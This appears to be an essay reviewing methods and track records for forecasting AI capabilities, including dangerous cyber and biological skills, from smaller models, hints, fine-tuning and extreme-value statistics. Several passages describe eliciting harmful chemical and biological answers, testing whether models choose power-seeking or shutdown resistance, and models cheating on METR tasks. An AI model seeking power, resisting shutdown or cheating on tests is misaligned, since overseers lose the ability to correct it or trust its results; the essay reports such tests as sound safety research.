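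When chance affects whether a model learns an ability, a smaller sibling's failure is weaker evidence about the target. If each of three smaller models had a 20 percent chance of learning an ability, all three would fail about half the time, so three failures would be weak evidence that the ability was out of reach. Now suppose the target had a 60 percent chance of learning it, and that models scored about 70 percent if they learned it and near zero if they didn't. The average forecast would be about 42 percent, a score the target would almost never get. The developer should instead report the 60 percent chance of success and the score expected if the model succeeds. The 17–69 percent interval in the example with three siblings would not fit this case, because it assumes that results cluster around one value and these would cluster around two.

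A checkpoint of the target that has already learned the ability settles a question that no number of siblings can.

### Abilities that fall before they rise

Zhao and colleagues also trained models to count upwards from one number to another. As the models became wider, their average accuracy first fell and then rose, although the successful runs became more accurate with each increase in width. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded, and it rose again when more did.

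Language models have shown the same U-shape. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. When other researchers later tested still larger models, performance on most of the winning tasks improved again.

A falling score in a developer's small models is therefore not a reason to expect a low score from the target. The slope of the siblings' lead can have the wrong sign, and the methods for weighting slopes would then pull the forecast in the wrong direction. Testing several seeds at each size would show whether success is becoming rarer or every model is getting worse, but this is practical only for small models.

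### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast than loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to the incorrect answer choices. They studied five model families on 12 benchmarks and followed each question through the calculation that produces a score.

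1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could have written.
2. The tester divides this by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share.
3. The model gets the point if the correct answer has the largest share.

At the first step, the results followed compute closely. On one set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. That share fell to about 40 percent after the second step and fell further after the third.

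A model's score on a multiple-choice question depends on the probability it gives each wrong option as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40 percent on a question with four options. It gets the point if the other 60 percent is spread evenly, because each wrong option then has 20 percent, but not if one wrong option has all 60 percent. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict the probability of each wrong option too.

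Wrong answers often become more probable as models grow, because larger models are better at recognising plausible answers. The probabilities of wrong answers vary by orders of magnitude between questions on which the correct answer is equally likely. The Brier score does not solve this problem, since it also depends on those probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong answer on every question, but they have not shown that such trends extrapolate.

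They argue that these variations do not cancel out across questions. But Bhagia's group predicted multiple-choice accuracy with an average error of about 4 points, so the problem can't always be severe. It is probably worst when scores are near chance and small changes in the probabilities of the wrong options decide many answers. A developer's small models are likely to score near chance on a difficult test of biological knowledge. The developer would lose less information by recording the probability of the correct answer before comparing it with the other options.

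### Smooth changes can still be unpredictable or fast

People who debate whether emergence is real often conflate three claims: that the underlying skill improves smoothly, that forecasters can predict the improvement from smaller models, and that developers will have time to respond. Any of these can be true without the others.

The best evidence on whether abilities improve smoothly is mixed. Rescoring the same answers removed the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic, but the experiments with many seeds found that individual small models really did jump, although the chance of success changed gradually. Nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times to see which pattern it follows. If a skill improves smoothly, models that fail the whole task can stay in the reference class, as long as testers measure something finer than whether the model completes the task. If single training runs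 jump, each comparison model is one draw from a distribution, so the class needs several models of each size.

A measure can improve smoothly without helping testers predict when an ability will appear. The probability of a correct answer can follow compute closely even when the score calculated from it does not, and loss on a task can improve for years without showing when success will begin. Sudden changes can also be predictable. Howe predicted within a narrow interval when tiny models would learn induction, even though they learned it abruptly. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weaker models on the task and could in some cases predict when scores would rise above chance for models trained with up to four times the compute. A comparison model's usefulness for prediction therefore depends mainly on whether testers can find a measurement in it that changes before the ability appears.

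How much time a developer has to respond depends on how far apart its tested models are. In the ten-step example, suppose that the logit of success per step rises by 1.5 with each tenfold increase in compute, and the current model completes 11 percent of tasks. A model with ten times the compute would complete about 58 percent. The skill improves smoothly and the developer could have predicted this result, but if it waited for a test result before acting, it would have no warning. Testing a model with about three times the compute first would have shown 33 percent completion and left some time to prepare.

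If developers' compute grows fourfold a year, an ability that needs ten times more compute is about 20 months away. Post-training, however, can add skills within weeks with almost no increase in total compute. A reference class ordered by compute can therefore miss a change caused by a new training method, even if its models are spaced closely enough to catch changes due to scale. To catch such a change, developers would need to repeat the dangerous capability tests during post-training, often enough that they could still stop the run.

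## What can be learned when small models fail every task?

Before a dangerous ability first appears, every comparison model may score zero on the test for it, which leaves no finite logit to weight or extrapolate. Statisticians often add half a success and half a failure to each result to avoid this problem. But 0 of 10 then becomes −3.0 logits and 0 of 100 becomes −5.3, so the figure mostly reflects how many attempts the testers made. If every model scored zero but the older ones had fewer attempts, the adjusted scores would falsely show ability declining.

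### How much a zero rules out

A model with a true success rate of p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the success rate after n failures and no successes. The bound is about 3 percent for 100 failures and roughly 3/n for any large n. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent at this confidence level therefore takes about 3,000 failures.

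If testers spread the 100 attempts over 100 tasks, the 3 percent limit applies only to the average success rate across tasks. The model might still solve one kind of task every time, if that kind makes up less than 3 percent of the tasks. A few failed attempts at a task are weak evidence that the model can't solve it. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Two modified versions of the agent later solved 7 of those 83 tasks at least once, with 10 successes in 664 runs. The paper does not attribute these successes to the modifications, because an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail eight runs in a row 43 percent of the time.

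Pooling zeros from several models helps less than it seems to, because the extra zeros come from the models least like the target. Suppose three siblings each fail 100 attempts. The 300 failures limit their average success rate to about 1 percent, but the largest sibling could still have a rate of 3 percent if the other two never succeed.

Even a tight limit on the largest sibling's success rate can leave a wide range of possible results for the target. Suppose success rises by 2 logits with each tenfold increase in compute, and the target has 100 times the compute of the largest sibling. A hundred failures in a hundred attempts are compatible with the sibling having a true success rate of 3 percent or of 1 in 10,000. The target would succeed 63 percent of the time in the first case and 0.5 percent in the second. After 3,000 failures, the 63 percent would drop to about 5 percent, but this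 assumes the forecaster knows the slope, and zeros contain no information about the slope.

### Zeros on a task with several steps

A model can also score zero on a long task because it fails at a step unrelated to the ability being studied. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes tests of security agents in which Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing an earlier state of the task. Intermediate checks showed that it had mostly failed to reach that state.

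In 2024, Phuong and colleagues avoided this problem by starting two Gemini models from a prepared state at each of a task's four milestones. Each model failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out what those 40 failures rule out, and the answer depends on what a failure costs the agent. If the agent passes each milestone with a small probability p and makes B attempts in total, its chance of finishing is about

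B · p⁴ if every failure sends it back to the start, and

(B · p)⁴ / 24 if it keeps all its progress.

In the first case, the 40 failures show with 97.5 percent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing within 169 attempts. In the second case, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. An intruder who keeps access to each computer they break into is closer to the second case.

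Both figures assume that the agent has no other route to the goal and never does better in real use than it did from the prepared states. The second assumption can fail. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which milestone-based estimates were lower than agents' actual success rates.

### Many attempts at each problem

The most direct way to measure an ability that ordinary tests miss is to keep sampling. If a model solves a problem once in 5,000 tries, 20,000 tries will probably produce a few successes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled a massive number of answers from small models and found consistent improvement that conventional tests had missed.

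Attackers can also try many times. For a problem with success rate p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers call *pass@k*. Measuring it for large k takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually measure it for small k, plot it on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies several faults in this method. The points on the plot all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are noisier than others. The relation may also become straight only at values of k larger than those measured. In the paper's tests, the line often predicted success rates above 100 percent.

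Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how much difficulty varies between problems:

1. They give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and break ties in favour of the problem with the fewest attempts.
2. They assume that the problems' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that makes the observed results most probable.
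3. They average 1 − (1 − p)^k over that curve.

Variation in success rates between problems greatly affects how many a model solves with repeated attempts. If every problem has a success rate of 1 percent, a model will solve 63 percent of them within 100 attempts and nearly all of them within 1,000. If the rates average 1 percent but follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, it will solve 50 percent within 100 attempts and 91 percent within 1,000, because many problems are much harder than average.

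Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, using records of 10,000 attempts at each problem. For up to 1,000 attempts, its predictions were closer to the true results than those of the older methods. The harmful requests tested whether a model would comply, not whether it has a dangerous skill.

The method assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from failures. It also needs some successes. If a model fails every attempt at every problem, the best-fitting curve puts all the success rates at zero, and the forecast is zero for any number of attempts.

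Making thousands of attempts is too expensive for the longest tests. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at AISI's cyber range costs about $3,000 to $5,000, so 3,000 attempts would cost at least $9 million. A model's success over many attempts can also be a poor guide to its success in one. The same researchers ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, by average success and by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.62 for 5 attempts but only 0.05 for 50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

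### Giving away part of the solution

Another option is to make the task easier until small models can do some of it. Van Adrichem and colleagues do this with three kinds of hints: the first part of a worked solution, the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden, and a stronger model's influence on each word of the answer. By varying the size of the hint, they turn one test into a series of easier ones.

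In its simplest form, their formula is

logit(accuracy) = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of the model's compute or size, H is the size of the hint, and the three β values are constants. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. A bigger hint therefore has the same effect as a bigger model, at a fixed exchange rate. Suppose that three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 12, 27 and 50 percent when they see half of each solution. Those scores are −2, −1 and 0 logits, so the slope is 1 logit per tenfold increase. If results with smaller hints show that losing the half-solution costs 5 logits, the largest of the three would score only 0.7 percent unaided. A model with 1,000 times its compute would score 12 percent.

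The researchers fitted the formula to the smaller models in five families and predicted the unaided scores of the larger ones. They averaged the forecasts from the first two kinds of hint and compared the result with a plain S-curve fitted to unaided scores. The hinted forecast was closer for the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons. Across all tests, the median error was 4.3 percentage points with hints and 21 without. In the most extreme case, the S-curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted a score near 100 percent for the largest one. The true score was 12 percent, and the hinted forecast missed it by 3 points.

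This is the best evidence so far that near-zero scores can support a forecast across model sizes, but it is weaker than the 17 out of 19 figure suggests. Many of the comparisons reuse the same family with one more model in the fit, so they are not independent. The main comparison also leaves out cases where every model in the family scored zero. Those cases are needed to measure how often the method raises a false alarm, and a forecaster couldn't exclude them in advance without knowing whether the target will succeed.

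In the one family trained specifically for studying scale, the first two kinds of hint led to opposite errors when the researchers extrapolated beyond ten times the compute. Hiding words gave forecasts that were too low, and showing the first part gave forecasts that were too high. The average did well because the errors cancelled, which might not happen elsewhere. Very weak models also gained little from these hints. Those trained with less than 10^22 operations solved at most 12 percent of school mathematics problems even when shown the full worked solution.

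Help from a stronger model worked better there. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, the researchers predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 points. The forecasts relied on several training runs at most sizes. With mostly one run per size, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points, as expected given the large differences between random seeds.

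### Fine-tuning the small models

Hints help a model at the time of the test. Snell and colleagues instead trained small models on the task itself, which made scores rise above chance at a higher loss, and so in weaker models. More training examples moved that point further. They described the pattern with two formulas:

score = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

E(D) = k · (ln D)^α + c

Here L is a model's pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which scores start to rise, D is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants. The researchers fitted both formulas to small models trained on different amounts of data. They then reduced D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which models without this training should start to succeed.

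They used checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It could predict success at up to 4.3 times the compute of the strongest remaining checkpoint on exam questions and 3.9 times on school mathematics, but only 2.3 times on judging grammar and 1.9 times on common sense. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, these margins give between about six months and a year of warning.

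For bigger models, a prediction within the 0.1 tolerance can still be far off in model size. Snell and colleagues also looked at hard programming problems, of which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 percent. They predicted that success would begin at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would take 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to almost a threefold error in model size. Nobody has trained a Llama 2 model large enough to test the prediction.

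Snell and colleagues also doubt that the method will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills. A model may learn the format of an exam from a few hundred examples, but probably not how to carry out a long attack.

### Predicting the worst case from ordinary ones

A developer may also want to know whether a model that never misbehaved in testing will misbehave after release, when it might answer billions of queries. A query that produced no harmful answers in testing can still have a small chance of producing one, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the query's *elicitation probability*. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the paper tries to predict how high those probabilities will be after release.

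They use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the values themselves. For one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line that a forecaster can extend.

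Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores behave in this way. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

for large ψ, with a negative. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

Each time n grows tenfold, this score rises by a constant amount, so −ln p shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Applying that factor twice more gives about 1 in 460 for the most dangerous query in 10,000, and about 1 in 60 for the most dangerous in 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

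They tried this on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the other forecasts were very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

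Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a key word. The forecasts also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though a model may choose differently when it can act on its choice.

When harmful answers are rare, many full answers must be sampled to find one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number needed. The researchers steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers and then correct for the steering. An answer that the steered copy is 1,000 times as likely to give as the original is counts as a thousandth of an answer.

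### When the worst queries are of a different kind

The straight line can fail badly if the most dangerous queries are unlike the ones in the test. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test with 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing no such queries, while 100,000 queries after release would contain about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores describe only the common kinds of query, even if a line fits them well.

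Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real users' prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven pretrained models, the forecast was too low for some numbers of deployment prompts. At the number where the forecast for each model was worst, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

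These figures come from only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used, and from the least favourable deployment size for each model. They don't show that forecasts from 1,000 queries are usually off by a factor of 100. But underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, and adding test queries helps only if they include the rare kinds of query.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting formula can fix this when the common queries carry little information about the rare ones. They propose fine-tuning the model until its worst cases fall on the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Their first attempts on the toxic prompts ruined the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. Gentler fine-tuning left nearly all the answers normal and cut the squared error by a factor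 of 3.2.

### More queries or a larger model

Jones's method and Kazdan's both predict what one existing model will do over more queries or more attempts. The model stays the same, so the main danger is that the test queries are unrepresentative. A forecast for a larger model has to predict how the probabilities themselves will change, and even a thousand times more queries to the small model would not show how a thousandfold increase in compute changes them.

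| Method | What increases | By how much, in tests | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts (Kazdan and colleagues) | Attempts by one model | Up to 1,000 attempts per problem | Mathematics, programming, harmful requests |
| Extreme values (Jones and colleagues) | Queries to one model | Up to about 1,000 times | Chemical and biological misuse, misaligned choices |
| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Size or compute of the model | 1,000 times the compute in one forecast | Mathematics and exam questions |
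| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Compute of the model | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Exam questions, mathematics, grammar, common sense |

Researchers have tested two of the four methods on harmful behaviour, both of which make predictions within a single model. Those tests mostly measured how often a model's refusals fail. The other two methods predict the abilities of larger models, but they have been checked only on ordinary benchmarks, so none of the four has a record of forecasting a dangerous skill in a model that did not yet exist.

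Hints look like the most promising method to try on hacking tasks. The people who build a cyber range know the chain of attacks that solves it, so testers could replay the first 30 of 32 steps, then the first 25, then the first 20, and see how far each sibling gets from there. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run this way, but they have not tried it. A developer could first backtest the idea on older ranges, using only models that had failed them, and include some ranges that later models still fail to count false alarms.

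Hints are harder to provide in biology because a worked solution or a set of training examples for making a pathogen would itself be dangerous to write down. A developer might have to limit the hints to harmless tasks that need similar skills. If the siblings score zero even with large hints, the developer has only an upper limit on their abilities and has to base its forecast for the target on stronger models from outside the family.

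## How accurate have capability forecasts been?

A developer choosing among these methods needs to know how inaccurate past forecasts have been. An average error across all of them would mean little, because it would combine a coding score that OpenAI predicted from its own small models with researchers' guesses about the decade of a mathematical breakthrough. Deciding which past forecasts to average is also a choice of reference class. The forecasts are easier to interpret when grouped by the evidence each forecaster had.

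### Forecasts from a developer's own smaller models

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI registered the prediction before training ended. It fitted a power law to smaller models and, as Krajewski and colleagues describe, extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models with a thousandth of the compute. GPT-4's actual performance was close to the prediction.

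The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also describes several choices behind this result. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and plotted the forecast for the third-easiest group. It said the other five forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Small models rarely solve the hardest problems, so a test of a dangerous skill is probably more like the 15 that OpenAI left out than the group it plotted.

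In 2024 Meta published a comparable success, its two-step forecast for Llama 3, which was only slightly too low.

Two successes and no failures would be compatible with a success rate as low as 22 percent, even if developers had published every such forecast. But developers choose which forecasts to publish. Suppose ten developers make one forecast each and five miss badly. If only the five good forecasts appear in launch reports, readers would see a perfect record for a method that fails half the time.

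Outsiders can rarely check whether developers have withheld failed forecasts, because developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Those redactions did not concern failed forecasts, but under a similar arrangement a developer could register every forecast with an outside evaluator, who would later publish how many had failed without revealing the details.

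### Tests across many benchmarks

Studies that report every benchmark they tried give a better idea of typical errors. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of the research institute Epoch AI extrapolated the scores of 11 model designs to ten times the compute. His forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average, while forecasts for individual tasks were off by 18. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average, so a developer forecasting the score on a single hacking test should expect an error closer to 18 points than to 6.

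Two papers from 2025 seem to contradict each other. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Lourie and colleagues, reanalysed published results and found predictable improvement in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. That December, Krajewski and colleagues reported predicting accuracy at up to 6.7 times the compute with an average error of 2 points.

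Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves to models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 operations, and compared a simple power law with a more flexible formula that allows the trend to bend. These are five of their 12 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Error, power law | Error, flexible formula | Power-law error as a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.6% |
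| ARC Easy (school science) | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.4% |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 1.7 | 0.3 | 7.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 5.6 | 8.1 | 9.7% |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 0.7 | 13.4% |

The errors are small partly because the scores are near the top or bottom of the scale. The SciQ figures imply scores of about 93 percent, which leaves little room to rise. The LBPP figures imply scores of about 11 percent, so a miss of 1.5 points is proportionally large. The choice of formula could also triple an error or cut it by four fifths, and a forecaster would not know in advance which formula to trust.

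Lourie's group asked whether scores follow a regular trend at all, while Krajewski's group measured how far a fitted curve missed. A curve with the wrong shape can still predict the target score to within 3 points if the score changes little between the last data point and the target. Krajewski's group also kept the design, data and ratio of tokens to parameters the same within each of these fits, whereas Lourie's group compared results from different set-ups.

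Krajewski and colleagues also left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because noise in those scores disturbed the fit. This is reasonable for measuring a trend, but it removes the cases that resemble most tests of dangerous capabilities.

The 2-point error is therefore a fair guide when a developer scales up an unchanged recipe by less than ten times and its small models can already partly pass the test. A developer should give more weight to Lourie's 39 percent if it changes its data or post-training, or if its small models score near chance.

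### Forecasts from industry trends

Other forecasters extend trends across the whole industry. Apollo Research's forecasts (Pimpale et al., February 2025) used release dates and Elo ratings to predict scores for January 2026. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario of very fast progress, predicted a score on the same programming benchmark. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by experts, company leaders and Todd himself. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) scored a forecast of METR's time horizon less than two months after it was made.

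| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified with simple scaffolding, January 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | February 2025 | 54% | About 74% | 20 points too low |
| SWE-Bench Verified with the best scaffolding, January 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | February 2025 | 87% | About 81% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-Bench Verified, end of August 2025 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | 85% | About 75% | 10 points too high |
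| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | From August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | At least 62 points too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 (Todd) | From August 2025 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | At least 30 points too low |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra) | January 2026 | 24 hours | About a working week by November | Too low by a factor of about 1.7 so far |

Apollo's two forecasting errors were in opposite directions. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, while the model scored about 74 percent on the benchmark's leaderboard for a minimal scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had expected good scaffolding to add 33 percentage points, but it added only about 7. Models had become better at planning and checking their own work, which scaffolds used to do for them.

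The forecasters warned that their forecasts might be too low because they ignored recent gains from extra computation at the time of use. That warning was therefore right only about simple scaffolding. They also assumed that a perfect score was possible. If some of the benchmark's problems are faulty, the curve should level off below 100 percent, and allowing for this would have lowered the higher forecast. In the backtest, the method had typically missed by 9.5 points, about half its error on simple scaffolding.

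*AI 2027* expected progress too soon. The best score was about 64 percent when the scenario came out, according to a comment in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), so models made about half the expected gain in the time available. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a LessWrong post from the same month, said there had been reasonably strong arguments that models would have a time horizon of 8 hours by then. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Models passed 8 hours about six months later, by METR's central estimate.

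Todd's two forecasts missed by far more, partly because Todd read scores on the wrong scale. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. In logits, these steps are 0.7 and 0.8, while a rise from 10 to 12 percent is only 0.2, so adding percentage points to a low score makes a forecast too low.

Trend forecasts have also worked over longer periods. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves, and then agents. His estimate for the largest training run of 2024, around 5 × 10^25 operations, was about right. The story's technical forecasts mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not.

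### Why time-horizon forecasts are hard to score

METR's time horizon is now the most widely used measure of progress in AI agents. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it and estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to complete each of more than a hundred software tasks, usually by paying people to try them.
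2. It gives the model six runs at each task and looks for runs in which the model cheated.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. The AI usually works several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. A model with a two-hour horizon solves two-hour tasks half the time on average, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

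The horizon had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, by ryan_greenblatt's figures, but about every 135 days in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 depended on which rate forecasters expected to continue. On 14 January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, about 5 hours, and the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for some of the recent speed-up and forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

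Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model might have barely improved on the old one or might already have passed Cotra's median for December. The raw results were more persuasive, because Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours. In March, Cotra no longer found 24 hours very plausible and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

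METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

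If a working week is 40 hours, models reached Cotra's 80th percentile before the end of the year. The median was too low by a factor of 1.7, which is less than three months of progress at the current rate. Cotra's revised guess may turn out too high, but "about a working week" is too rough a figure to tell. A horizon of 40 hours in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, would grow to just under 80 hours by the end of December if it doubled every 3.6 months.

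The level of the horizon is uncertain for several reasons. When METR (2026) expanded the suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent. It also judged that noise in the human times might inflate the leading models' horizons enough to justify a cut of about 30 percent, with a possible range from no cut to 60 percent. In May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks, and the November update added much longer ones.

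The growth rate of time horizons appears more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and for people's failed attempts. Individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks, and this could change the doubling time too.

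Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted across the 2-to-30-minute range could make later progress look easier than it will be.

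Success on these tasks is also weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizon estimates derived from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model in September, Naam compared a horizon of 26.7 hours with an internal figure equivalent to 12 minutes at OpenAI.

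Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from a general index of AI ability, not from a METR measurement. In October, Todd considered 6 hours by the end of the year to be on track, and even that is 30 times as long as 12 minutes. Staff may give models vague or impossible requests, which METR's tasks exclude, so the internal data measure something different.

Other test results are consistent with Naam's comparison. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster can therefore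 underestimate benchmark results while overestimating how well models do the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Few people have made forecasts of dangerous capabilities that are precise enough to check. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues, who ran the milestone tests on Gemini models, also asked professional forecasters to predict when models would score highly on their tests. The typical predictions ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the skill.

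For hacking, events have been closer to the early end of that range. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview could break through AISI's 32-step corporate network. The forecasters had considered different tests, so this result can indicate the direction of their error but not its exact size. They did at least expect these skills within years, when the Gemini models were still failing every unaided run at the milestones.

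Experts on biology did much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Its report, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), found that most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it in April 2025, so the typical forecast was at least five years too late.

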